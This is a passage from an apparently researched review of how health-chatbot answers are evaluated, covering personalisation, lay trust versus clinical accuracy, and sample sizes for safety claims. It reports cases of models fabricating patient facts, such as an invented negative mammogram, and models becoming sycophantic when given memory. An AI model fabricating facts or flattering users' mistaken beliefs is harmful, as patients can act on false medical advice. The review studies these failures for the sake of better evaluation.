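|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, 95 questions | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Autorater, same 95 questions | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Clinicians, 22 web searches | −0.09 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Clinicians, 27 templates | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Clinicians, 46 patient calls | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

On this scale, 0 means moderately helpful, 0.5 very helpful and 1 extremely helpful. The clinicians therefore thought that a record typically turned a moderately helpful answer into a very helpful one. The autorater gave the top score to nearly all the answers based on full notes.

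The wording of the item probably exaggerates the improvement. It told raters to give a low rating to a response that was "safe but entirely generic", so answers written without a record were bound to lose marks. The item on actionable advice also asked for guidance tailored to the record. The one item labelled as personalisation, from a general rubric called SHARP, asked only whether the tone was appropriate, and clinicians' scores on it barely differed (0.91, 0.99 and 0.93).

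The comparison was also uneven because the model received detailed instructions on how to communicate with patients when it had a record, but only the question when it didn't. To check the effect of this, the team added similar instructions without a record. The autorater's average helpfulness score rose from 0.18 to 0.26, compared with 0.93 for answers with a short summary, so the instructions explain little of the difference.

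A short summary seems to provide most of the benefit. On web searches, clinicians scored the answers lower when the model had the full notes, although with only 22 questions this could easily be chance (p = 0.21). This is worth testing on a larger sample, because longer notes give a model more old or irrelevant material to misuse. Full notes are also difficult for raters, because an average set would take most of an hour to read, and a clinician in a hurry might miss the same detail the model missed.

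### Mistakes that come with personal data

Some of the harms in the study arose because the model used the record. It sometimes focused too narrowly on past conditions. For example, it considered only one patient's existing diagnoses as causes of skin redness. Another patient asked how to care for the skin after a biopsy. The model assumed the patient meant one from three years earlier, though the record showed later appointments and clinicians thought a newer biopsy was more likely.

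The most common problem was treating old information as current. The autorater flagged errors about time in 2.8% of answers based on summaries and 5.7% of those based on full notes. One patient asked in November about the results of a recent culture, a laboratory test for infection. The model described an antibiotic from August as the current treatment, although that course would have ended months earlier.

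The invented mammogram result shows how convincing these mistakes can be. The model told the woman that her scan was negative and that her 10-year risk of breast cancer was 2.1%, below the 3.5% average for her age. Her full record listed the mammogram as overdue and mentioned a sister who had breast cancer at 43. The woman might have realised something was wrong if she hadn't had the scan, but not if she was waiting for the result. A clinician with the full record could have caught the mistake in either case.

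Clinicians also noticed when the model found the right facts but missed what they implied. In reply to a question about possible bronchitis, it mentioned the patient's history of blood clots and use of a combined contraceptive pill, and recommended seeing a doctor in person. The clinicians agreed that both facts were relevant, but said the answer should have warned that the pill was a concern for someone who had had clots. The answer would have received full marks on a rubric that checked only whether it mentioned the clots and the pill.

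A small panel could miss unsupported claims about the patient, which the autorater flagged in roughly 2% to 3% of answers. At a rate of 2%, a panel that rated 50 answers would have a 36% chance of seeing none.

Sayres and colleagues also had a model revise the answers that the autorater had flagged. Errors about time in answers based on full notes fell from 162 to four. However, the same autorater judged the revisions, so clinicians might still have objected to some of them.

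### Too much personalisation

Over-personalisation means using personal information where it is unhelpful or unwelcome. The health-record study's item for this covered forced connections, needless explanations of how the answer used the record, and details that feel intrusive.

One answer in the study was both well personalised and over-personalised. A nursing student with anaemia asked about the symptoms of abnormal levels of ferritin, a protein that stores iron. The model focused on low ferritin, the more likely problem. It also remarked on her demanding course and told her that her medicated shampoo had nothing to do with her ferritin. The clinician rated the answer very helpful and didn't comment on the shampoo. Irrelevant details may not matter much when the main advice is good, but a rubric that rewards each use of the record would encourage more of them.

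Raters may need examples to judge when an answer has too many personalising phrases. The same rubric rewards answers for tying advice to the patient's data, with phrases such as "Because your A1C is 8.1%" (A1C measures blood sugar), and marks them down for too many phrases like "Based on your".

The autorater found over-personalisation in no more than about 1% of answers. It may have been too lenient, because language models seem to consider more personal facts relevant than people do. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, three people judged about 20% of personal facts relevant to particular requests, while language models judged 40% to 60% relevant. For a user with 20 known facts, people would consider four relevant and a model would consider eight to 12 relevant. The model could then judge that an answer using exactly those four had missed at least half of the relevant facts.

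Those requests weren't specifically about health, where people without medical training may be too strict about what is relevant. Someone who doesn't know about the risk of clots could easily think a contraceptive pill is irrelevant to a cough.

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots over-personalise their answers when they remember earlier conversations. They defined over-personalisation as irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Adding memory lowered the models' scores by 26% to 61%. Some of this drop was inevitable, because a chatbot that remembers nothing about a user can't bring up irrelevant facts about them.

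The results for sycophancy are more worrying. Hu and colleagues scored models out of 100 on how well they resisted false statements linked to a user's interests. With a simple memory system, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 81.0 to 38.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.6 to 61.6. These models are old, the conversations weren't medical, and a language model did the scoring. But if health chatbots behave similarly, patients might give high personalisation ratings to answers that agree with their mistaken theories.

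### People rating answers to their own questions

People who ask a health question know what they have already tried and what they can't afford, so they can judge whether an answer fits them. The best example of having askers rate the answers is a study of Wayfinding AI, a Google prototype that asks users for more information about their situation. For *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) recruited 130 US adults who had a health question of their own and weren't health professionals. Each person discussed their question with both Wayfinding AI and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash model it was based on, in random order, for at least three minutes each. They rated each system after using it and compared the two at the end.

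Wayfinding AI's first reply contained a specific clarifying question in 87.7% of conversations, compared with 8.0% for the standard model. For example, a person trying to understand a test result might be asked whether they had recently had an infection, surgery or an injury. Conversations about the cause of symptoms were also longer with Wayfinding AI, averaging 5.0 turns compared with 3.3.

In the direct comparison, people thought Wayfinding AI was more helpful, better tailored to their situation and better at understanding their goals. They also preferred it for the relevance of its questions, but this was not a very fair comparison because the standard model rarely asked any. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, help in achieving their goal or which system to use for a future topic.

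People can recognise that an answer fits them better and still not want to repeat the process. Answering questions takes effort that may not be worthwhile for a simple query. A developer who asked only about tailoring would have missed this reluctance.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the questions themselves, because the layout also differed. Wayfinding AI put its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another, while the standard model used a single column. The team chose this layout after earlier interviews in which only one of 10 people directly answered a prototype's questions when they appeared among long answers. The layout may therefore have been essential to making the questions work, but it could also have affected the ratings in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that their results reflect both changes. Testing Wayfinding AI in one column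 as well would have helped to separate their effects.

The ratings also can't show whether Wayfinding AI gave better medical advice.

Outside raters may not be able to replace the person who asked the question. In *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected people's ratings of 155 conversations with health coaching chatbots and found that the ratings differed significantly from the judgements of health experts and a language model. Sayres, Hao and colleagues say it is unclear how well ratings made afterwards match the preferences of the people asking.

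Outside raters may struggle to judge personalisation partly because they don't know everything the user needs. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tested AI agents on computer tasks, a simulated user given the user's full need was better at telling success from failure than judges outside the conversation. The simulated user was a language model, so this is only indirect evidence about patients.

This design makes it hard to measure agreement between raters. *PREFINE* (2025), a study of personalised stories, could not use Fleiss' kappa because no two people rated the same story. A health study could ask a few outsiders to rate some of the conversations, with a note from each asker about what they wanted. This would show how closely the outsiders' ratings match the askers', though a low match wouldn't show who was right.

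Health studies commonly ask people whether advice feels relevant, but less often test whether tailoring it made a difference. *Tailoring in eHealth lifestyle interventions targeting people with cardiometabolic conditions* reviewed 27 tailored digital programmes for people with heart and metabolic conditions. Only 12 evaluated the tailoring, mostly by asking people how relevant or appealing they found it, and four of those 12 compared it with an untailored version.

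### Does feeling personally addressed raise trust?

If people trust an answer more simply because it seems to be about them, their ratings will be a poor guide to whether it used their information correctly. Several studies suggest this happens, although none tests it directly for health answers.

*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used chatbots for emotional support. Those who considered the chatbot more personalised also trusted it more. But people who already trust a chatbot may be more likely to feel it understands them, and the survey didn't measure whether the support was good.

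*Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. In this experiment, researchers applied painful heat to the arms of 102 adults and used a fake machine that supposedly reduced the pain. They told some people that the machine was personalised to their genetics and physiology, and others that it generally worked well. The first group reported more relief, although the effect in the main trial was small. Nothing was personalised, so the description alone made the difference. This result is about pain relief, though, and may not apply to trust in advice.

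Conversation may add to the effect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments on reasoning questions in which some AI advisers were set up to be wrong. Discussing a question with a language model changed people's answers much more than reading a fixed hint did. In an early interview for the Wayfinding project, one participant said the chatbot's questions made him feel "a little more confident that it wants to know more". He felt this before he had seen the answer, though his confidence may have been justified.

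These results make it likely that perceived personalisation raises trust even when the advice is wrong. A direct test would use four versions of each answer, with correct or incorrect advice and with or without the person's details. If the details raised trust equally for correct and incorrect advice, a high trust rating would be weak evidence that the chatbot had used them correctly. Because giving people wrong advice about their own health would be unethical, researchers would need to use invented profiles and explain the errors afterwards.

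### Who should check what

The asker and a clinician can each see things that the other can't, so it makes sense to give them different questions.

| Question | Best judge | Example from the health-record study |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer fit my aims? | Asker | A patient asking about one biopsy gets advice about another |
| Can I afford and manage what it suggests? | Asker | The model recommends physical therapy to a patient who had stopped because it "got expensive" |
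| Does it include personal details that are pointless or intrusive? | Asker | The medicated shampoo |
| Are the facts about the patient correct and up to date? | Clinician with the record, and the asker where possible | The antibiotic from August |
| Does it leave out an important fact? | Clinician with the record | The threatened miscarriage |
| Does it draw the right conclusion from the facts? | Clinician with the record | The contraceptive pill and the blood clots |
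| Does it consider causes that aren't in the record? | Clinician with the record | Skin redness |

Patients and clinicians need each other mainly for checking facts. If a record lists a medicine that the patient stopped taking last week, a clinician who relies on the record would mark an answer that mentions it as correct, but the patient would know it is out of date. Yet patients don't reliably catch mistakes about themselves. Users of the Dutch cancer diary app gave high ratings to advice that contained many such mistakes. It would help to show patients each personal claim separately and ask whether it is true now.

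Ideally, askers would write down what they want to know, and any limits on what they can do, before they see an answer. Otherwise a fluent answer may change what they think they wanted to know. The clinician should see this note as well as the record, because the record may not explain why the person is asking.

Developers should report askers' and clinicians' ratings separately. If an asker gives an answer five out of five for fit and a clinician gives it one because it relies on an invented test result, an average score of three would hide both the good fit and the invented result, and make a dangerous answer look mediocre.

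## Do lay ratings of trustworthiness follow medical accuracy?

To test whether lay people trust accurate answers more than inaccurate ones, a study needs lay ratings and expert judgements of the same answers, and some of the answers must be wrong. Few studies meet these conditions, and their results range from almost no link between trust and accuracy to quite a strong one.

### Accurate and inaccurate AI answers

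Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, recruited 300 people for three experiments. An earlier version, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives the details. The team took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer them too. Four physicians answered yes, maybe or no to whether each AI answer was accurate. The team labelled an answer high accuracy if no physician said no and at most two said maybe, and low accuracy if most said maybe or no. The team then chose 30 AI answers of each kind and 30 of the doctors' answers.

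In the experiment that matters most here, 96 people each rated 10 of these answers without knowing who had written them.

| Lay rating | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer valid? (yes) | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
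| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

People trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, but faults in the doctors' writing may have lowered the ratings of their answers. One answer, about how an American football player should tape his fingers, is full of typing errors, and another repeats most of the patient's question. Length doesn't explain the ratings, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words.

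Comparing the high-accuracy AI answers with the low-accuracy ones is more informative. People trusted the high-accuracy answers more, but only by 0.20 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10, so the accuracy label accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in trust.

The true link could be stronger, because some of the answers labelled "low accuracy" may have been accurate. Three maybes and a yes were enough for that label, even though no physician had called the answer wrong. The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers. Three of them rated the doctors' answers too and scored the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy than the doctors', but other physicians who didn't know the sources found no significant difference.

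### Ten lay raters and five physicians

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, March 2026) compared lay and physician ratings of newer models. The team asked three models for concise answers to 30 patient questions from the AskDocs forum. Ten lay people and five physicians rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one. The team then calculated how closely average lay trust followed physicians' average accuracy ratings across the 30 questions, which is the sample size behind the confidence intervals below.

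| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Trustworthiness (lay raters) | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 3.98 | 0.03 | −0.33 to 0.39 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.12 | −0.25 to 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 3.83 | 0.47 | 0.14 to 0.71 |

Physicians and lay raters ranked the models in the same order, but the gap between the best and worst models was 0.54 points in the physicians' ratings and only 0.15 in the lay raters'. In the Personal Health Agent study, end users also saw smaller differences than coaching experts did.

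The sample is far too small to show that lay people can judge Gemini's accuracy but not ChatGPT's. The difference between 0.47 and 0.03 is not statistically significant (p is about 0.07). The team also calculated 45 correlations between lay and physician ratings. Eight were significant, when about two would be expected by chance alone.

The ratings were noisy too, with a reliability of about 0.5 in each group even after averaging over raters. If this applies equally to the trust and accuracy ratings, we would expect the two to correlate at only √(0.49 × 0.50), or about 0.49, even if lay people judged accuracy perfectly. Gemini's 0.47 is almost that high, so luck probably raised it. Given this noise, the low figures for the other models don't rule out a moderate link.

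The instructions for the trust item asked whether an answer would "sound reliable and believable", which a wrong answer can easily do. The answers also contained few blatant errors for lay raters to notice, and physicians flagged invented facts in at most 0.7% of their ratings of any model. This meant the lay raters were mostly deciding between good answers and slightly better ones.

Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them as more accurate (a correlation of −0.37). If this holds up in a larger study, a panel that rewards easy reading could push a developer towards less accurate answers.

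### When experts and users like the same answers

Experts sometimes agree with the public. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions from a public forum where licensed therapists reply. Each question had one answer from a therapist and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The team asked 150 members of the public and 23 therapists to rate the answers, and mentioned AI only afterwards. Both groups found the AI answers clearer, more supportive and more respectful, and liked them more overall. The therapists also rated them as more professionally acceptable.

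This agreement doesn't show that lay ratings follow accuracy, because nobody rated accuracy. The team had already checked the answers for harmful content, so the raters had no dangerous advice to detect. Many of the questions were about topics such as relationships, which may not have a single correct answer.

Although people liked the AI answers, about three quarters of the public said they would rather turn to a human therapist, and only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a language model even for general information. A panel that collected only ratings of answers would have missed this reluctance.

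### Cancer patients who trusted the chatbot less

A Chinese study is better evidence that patients can be sceptical. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 written consultations from 17 oncologists and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. Twenty cancer patients rated the trustworthiness of both sets of answers, and three oncologists rated their accuracy. The team hid whether each answer came from an oncologist or GPT-4, and removed the chatbot's disclaimers and its advice to see a professional.

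| | Physicians' answers | Chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient education** | | |
| At least moderately trustworthy (patients) | 77.5% | 77.6% |
| Fully accurate (oncologists) | 95.1% | 92.4% |
| **Medical decisions** | | |
| At least moderately trustworthy (patients) | 93.3% | 50.7% |
| Fully accurate (oncologists) | 98.0% | 96.9% |

The patients trusted the chatbot as much as they trusted physicians to explain a symptom or test result, but sensibly trusted it much less to advise on treatment. Bai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about which tasks the chatbot is safe for.

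However, the patients' trust doesn't match the oncologists' accuracy ratings. The chatbot's accuracy was 2.7 points lower on education, where patients saw no difference, and only 1.1 points lower on decisions, where their trust fell by 43 points. By the published p-values, the accuracy gap is significant only on decisions, which would match the patients' trust, but those p-values don't fit the published counts. A standard chi-square test on the counts gives p = 0.001 for education and 0.09 for decisions, so there is a mistake somewhere.

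The patients were probably responding to something other than factual errors. Oncologists often knew the person they were writing to, while the chatbot had only the messages and couldn't ask questions. On decisions, patients also rated the chatbot's answers as less complete and much less empathetic than the physicians', although the oncologists found them equally complete. Suggesting diet changes to someone who is nauseous from chemotherapy involves no false statement, but a cancer patient can tell that it doesn't address what the person needs.

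The paper compares totals, so it doesn't show whether patients distrusted the particular answers that were wrong. The workload is also a concern, because each unpaid patient had about 426 consultations to judge, with two answers to each.

### Wrong advice that lay people rejected

The strongest evidence in favour of lay raters comes from *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, July 2026), in which 115 people rated 15 short chatbot replies about five common problems. For each problem, two replies were accurate and one was not. People trusted the inaccurate replies about two points less on a seven-point scale. Age, health literacy and experience with chatbots made no significant difference.

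| Inaccurate advice about | Judged it inaccurate | Unsure | Judged it accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| A child's high fever | 71.3% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| A rash | 58.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 31.3% | 27.0% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 41.7% | 22.6% | 35.7% |

The two-point difference is large, but it comes from only five wrong replies. The researchers also judged the replies' accuracy themselves, without asking a clinician. The task may have been easier than in real life, where someone who asks a chatbot about heartburn normally gets one answer. Everyone in the study saw three pieces of advice on each problem and could notice when one contradicted the other two.

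A much larger experiment without that advantage found almost no difference. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, randomly showed 5,151 people either correct or incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Average perceived accuracy was 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for incorrect ones. People were more sceptical about the medical questions, but doubting every answer doesn't help people identify the wrong ones.

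### The "beginner" was a doctor

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), a "beginner", an "advanced" evaluator and an "expert" compared two answers to each of 70 real questions about medicines, most of them from hospital doctors. One answer came from the drug information service at Hannover Medical School and the other from ChatGPT 3.5. All three evaluators preferred the service's answers at least 97% of the time. On its own, this result seems to show that even a novice can recognise good advice.

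None of the three evaluators was a lay rater. The "beginner" was a hospital doctor with a year's experience in internal medicine and toxicology, the "advanced" evaluator was a doctor with four years' experience, and the "expert" was a clinical pharmacologist with 23. All three co-wrote the paper. The blinding also failed, because they correctly identified ChatGPT's answers at least 98.6% of the time.

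The study is more useful as a warning about experts. Its evaluators agreed almost perfectly on which answers they preferred (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance like kappa, was 0.94), but much less on which answers contained factual errors (alpha was 0.49). The expert found errors in 39 of ChatGPT's answers, the beginner in 32 and the advanced evaluator in 23. If the expert was right about all 39, the advanced evaluator, a doctor with four years' experience, missed at least 16 of them.

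### What a lay rater can notice

The table puts the studies side by side.

| Study | Raters | Answers | What raters knew about the source | Did lay trust follow accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | 96 lay people | 60 from AI, 30 from doctors | Nothing | Barely |
| Afolabi and colleagues | 10 lay people, 5 physicians | 90 from AI | AI, but not which model | Unclear |
| Wang and colleagues | 150 lay people, 23 therapists | 90 from AI, 90 from therapists | Nothing | Not tested |
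| Bai and colleagues | 20 patients, 3 oncologists | 4,257 each from AI and physicians | Hidden | Not clearly |
| Denecke and Gabarron | 115 lay people | 15 from AI | A chatbot | Yes, for most errors |
| Warren and colleagues | 5,151 lay people | Correct or incorrect AI answers | A chatbot | Barely |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | 3 doctors | 70 each from AI and a drug service | Hidden, but they could tell | No lay raters |

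Some of the variation comes from weak study designs, but the kind of error probably matters too. Lay people can notice a fault when the evidence for it is in the question, the answer or their own experience. They can see when an answer ignores half of the question, recommends rest in one paragraph and exercise in the next, or overlooks a medicine the asker mentioned. Most adults also know something about heartburn and children's fevers.

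Lay readers are much less likely to notice an error that only medical knowledge would reveal. ChatGPT described Actrapid, which is insulin, as a painkiller in one of the Hannover answers, and tazobactam, which is given with an antibiotic, as a sedative in another. A lay reader would have no reason to doubt either statement. Wrong doses are also hard to notice, since few people would know that two paracetamol tablets every two hours, as in the earlier ibuprofen example, could be fatal.

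Missed red flags, the symptoms that may point to something serious, are even harder for lay raters to spot because the answer contains no false statement. When a patient with a history of breast cancer asked about persistent back pain, GPT-4 attributed the pain to muscles or joints. A physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread. A lay rater might notice that the answer doesn't mention her cancer, but not realise how much that matters.

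A bigger panel won't solve this, because averaging removes individuals' random errors but not their shared ignorance. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, a majority vote of all 115 people would have rejected the wrong advice about heartburn, fever and the rash, but not that about chest pain or the headache, the two symptoms for which delay could be especially dangerous.

### Asking narrower questions

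Narrow yes/no questions let lay raters check things such as whether an answer covers every part of the user's question, but they don't help raters judge a dose they know nothing about.

Letting raters say they don't know is also worthwhile. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) describes a task in which reviewers judge one section of a chatbot's answer at a time. They can say that it contains a harmful error, a trivial error or no error, or that they can't judge it without further research.

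Suppose 100 lay people read an answer with a wrong dose. Ten spot the mistake, 20 are sure the dose is right, and 70 can't tell. If they must reply yes or no, the 70 will probably judge by how the answer reads, and up to 90% of the panel will pass it. If they can also reply "don't know", a third of those who feel able to judge will report an error, and the 70 abstentions will show that most of the panel couldn't assess the dose.

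In the same task, reviewers see comments from people who have already read the answer, so one person who recognises a dangerous dose can alert everyone else. But the judgements are then no longer independent, and a confident but mistaken comment could mislead the whole panel. Researchers could collect each reviewer's private judgement before showing the comments.

### Giving raters something to check against

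With reference material, lay raters can check a health answer by reading carefully instead of relying on medical knowledge. In the study of radiology waiting rooms, patients gave higher trust ratings to ChatGPT's answer about breastfeeding after a scan, even though it conflicted with official guidance. Many would probably have noticed the conflict if they had first read a two-sentence summary of that guidance. Such a summary should come from a clinician or an official body and cover the most important facts, such as the maximum dose.

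A chatbot's own sources and confidence labels are no substitute for checking whether an answer is correct. Warren and colleagues found that these cues had a small effect on what people thought of an answer, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. In interviews, some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of it that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the facts, so she wouldn't need to, which suggests that such a label could make errors harder to catch.

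Reference material also changes what the panel measures, because real users won't have it. If a developer wants both perceived trustworthiness and a check on accuracy, raters should score their trust before they see the reference.

### Planting errors to test the raters

The most direct way to test whether a panel's trust ratings reflect accuracy is to show it answers known to be wrong. A clinician takes a sound answer and changes one thing, such as a dose, a drug interaction or a warning sign, while keeping the length and tone the same. A second clinician confirms that the original is safe and the change is dangerous. Half the raters, chosen at random, see the original, and the rest see the altered version.

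If raters trust the altered version clearly less, they are noticing that kind of error. If they trust both versions about equally, their ratings can't be used to tell whether real answers contain that error. Results for different kinds of error should stay separate, because a panel that notices contradictions may still miss wrong doses.

Researchers need to know how often raters reject good answers as well as how often they catch bad ones. On average, people judged 58% of the inaccurate replies in Denecke and Gabarron's study to be inaccurate, along with 14% of the accurate ones. Suppose lay raters with these rates checked 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 50 were wrong. They would flag 29 of the wrong answers and miss the other 21. They would also flag about 130 of the right answers, so only 18% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

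The same approach can measure whether people would follow an answer. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested Indian community health workers, who have more health training than a typical lay panel. In fairly clear-cut cases, they followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. The 26-point difference is a measure of how well their trust matched the accuracy of the advice. With a version of the chatbot whose interface slowed them down, they followed 90.5% of the correct answers and 9.1% of the incorrect ones, a difference of 81 points. People may therefore be able to detect more errors than they usually do, but a panel that spends 28 seconds on each answer is unlikely to show this.

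Planted errors have some practical problems:

- A handful isn't enough. If a panel catches all 10 planted dosing errors, its true detection rate for such errors could still be as low as 69%.
- Too many will make raters suspicious. A third of Denecke and Gabarron's replies were wrong, which is probably far more than a current chatbot's users would meet.
- Raters might remember the false advice, which is another reason to use invented patients and explain the errors afterwards.

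### Pairing the panel with clinicians

Even if a panel does well on planted errors, clinicians still need to judge the same answers, because nobody can plant every possible mistake. Several studies in the systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* had clinicians check AI answers for errors and harm, and found occasional inaccuracies but generally no major harmful errors. Since serious errors are rare, clinicians need to see many answers. A developer who sends them only the answers the panel distrusted will miss the mistakes that convinced the panel.

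Evaluators should link the panel's trust ratings to the clinicians' accuracy ratings answer by answer. Suppose a panel trusts 80 out of 100 answers and clinicians judge 90 to be accurate. The 10 inaccurate answers might all be among the 20 that the panel distrusted, or they might all be among the 80 that it trusted. The totals are the same in both cases, but the chatbot is much more dangerous in the second. A report should therefore state how many answers the panel trusted but the clinicians thought unsafe.

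One clinician per answer is not enough if the questions are broad. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the reliability of Afolabi and colleagues' five physicians gives a reliability of about 0.16 for a single physician, and a panel would need about 21 physicians to reach 0.8. Narrower questions and a shared reference answer would probably greatly reduce that number. Shekar and colleagues' experience also suggests that the clinicians shouldn't know which answers came from AI, since their opinion of AI can affect how they judge accuracy.

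Autoraters can't yet do this job, at least for omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether language models could distinguish complete medical answers from ones that left out something critical for the patient's safety. The area under the curve, the chance that a model ranks a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read more than 90% of all the answers.

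## What can a panel establish about clinical safety?

Clinical safety depends on what happens to people after they read an answer, including whether they get care in time. End-user panels usually don't observe these outcomes, because their members rate an answer without acting on it. Panels can still provide useful evidence about safety, since even good advice can lead to harm if readers misunderstand or ignore it.

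### What readers would do with an answer

A correct answer doesn't protect people who can't work out what to do next. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives an example in which a user told ChatGPT-5.5 that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. The reply advised them to sit down and sip water, gave a long list of symptoms that would justify an emergency call, and then covered common causes. It asked about the user's other symptoms only at the end, although Hua and colleagues consider this the right next step. To test whether this order confuses people, panel members could be asked to read the reply and write down what they would do. This would be a better test than asking them whether the reply was clear, because people who have misunderstood something often don't know it.

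Relevance matters because people skip advice that seems meant for someone else. If a woman with kidney disease mistakes a warning about ibuprofen for a routine disclaimer, the warning won't protect her.

Willingness to act on an answer affects safety whether the advice is good or bad. Someone may come to harm by following advice to take a dangerous dose, or by waiting when told to go to hospital. What people say they would do is only a rough guide to what they do when ill, but the developer still has a serious problem if half of a panel say they would ignore an urgent warning.

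Readers also notice obstacles that a clinician can't see. A single father may not go to hospital at night if nobody can look after his children, however clearly the chatbot recommends it.

How readers understand and act on an answer can matter as much as its medical accuracy. Suppose 2 answers in 1,000 are dangerous and 60% of readers would follow them. About 1.2 readers in 1,000 would then act on dangerous advice. If 1% of readers misunderstand a safe answer in an equally dangerous way, that adds about 10 readers in 1,000. Clinicians who checked only whether the answers were accurate would miss most of the danger in this example.

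Panels are much less useful for showing that dangerous answers are rare. Lay raters miss many medical errors, and even a panel of clinicians usually reviews too few answers to show this.

### Why 50 safe answers prove so little

Suppose clinicians check 50 answers and find none harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of finding none among n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes the chance 5%:

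(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 50 answers, p is 5.8%. A chatbot that gave harmful advice in one answer out of 17 would still have a 5% chance of passing the test. For larger numbers of answers, p is approximately 3 / n.

| Answers checked, none harmful | Highest compatible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 17 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even a rate of 1 harmful answer in 1,000 would mean 300,000 harmful answers a week if OpenAI's 300 million weekly health users each asked only one question.

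Adding raters to a panel makes it more likely that someone will spot a harmful answer, but it can't show how the chatbot would have answered other questions.

Even 3,000 answers may not be enough to show that the rate of harmful answers is below 1 in 1,000. The developer needs about 5,000 if reviewers catch only 60% of harmful answers, or about 4,700 in total if reviewers catch every harmful answer and find one. Clinician review cost $9.17 per answer in the study of Rwandan health workers' questions, so 3,000 reviews would cost about $27,500 at that price. A large company can easily afford that, but many research groups can't.

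### The questions decide which dangers can appear

The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. A chatbot could give safe answers to thousands of questions about sleep and vitamins and still give unsafe advice about a heart attack.

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 18,707 consumer health queries from six public test sets, including HealthBench. About 73% were low-risk. Only 5.5% were about managing a long-term condition, which is the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the US. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of queries and text copied from medical records in 0.6%.

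Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 queries, or 0.39% of the collection. If a developer drew 50 questions from it at random, there would be an 82% chance that none mentioned suicidal thoughts. If none did, the panel could not show how the chatbot responds to someone in that situation.

Doctor visits are an imperfect guide to what people ask chatbots, since a person with stable diabetes may see a doctor regularly and never ask a chatbot about it. Rajkomar and colleagues also identified older people from clues in the text, so their figure of 4.6% leaves out anyone who didn't mention their age. Conversation logs would be a better guide, although they too omit people who don't yet use the product.

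The choice of questions can also make a chatbot look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), 34 people at a US university put 212 health questions to four older models. Physicians rated only 67% of the answers as not harmful. But the study was a competition with a $1,000 prize for a participant whose entries got the highest harm ratings, so contestants had good reason to look for dangerous answers. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it can't show how often ordinary users would meet them.

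Developers need both kinds of sample. Suppose one question in 100 describes an emergency, and the chatbot mishandles a tenth of emergencies but nothing else. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. A random sample of 50 questions has a 5% chance of including a failure, while a sample of 50 different emergencies has a 99% chance. The developer can then use conversation logs to estimate how common emergencies are, and therefore how often the chatbot would fail in real use.

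### Can chatbots recognise an emergency?

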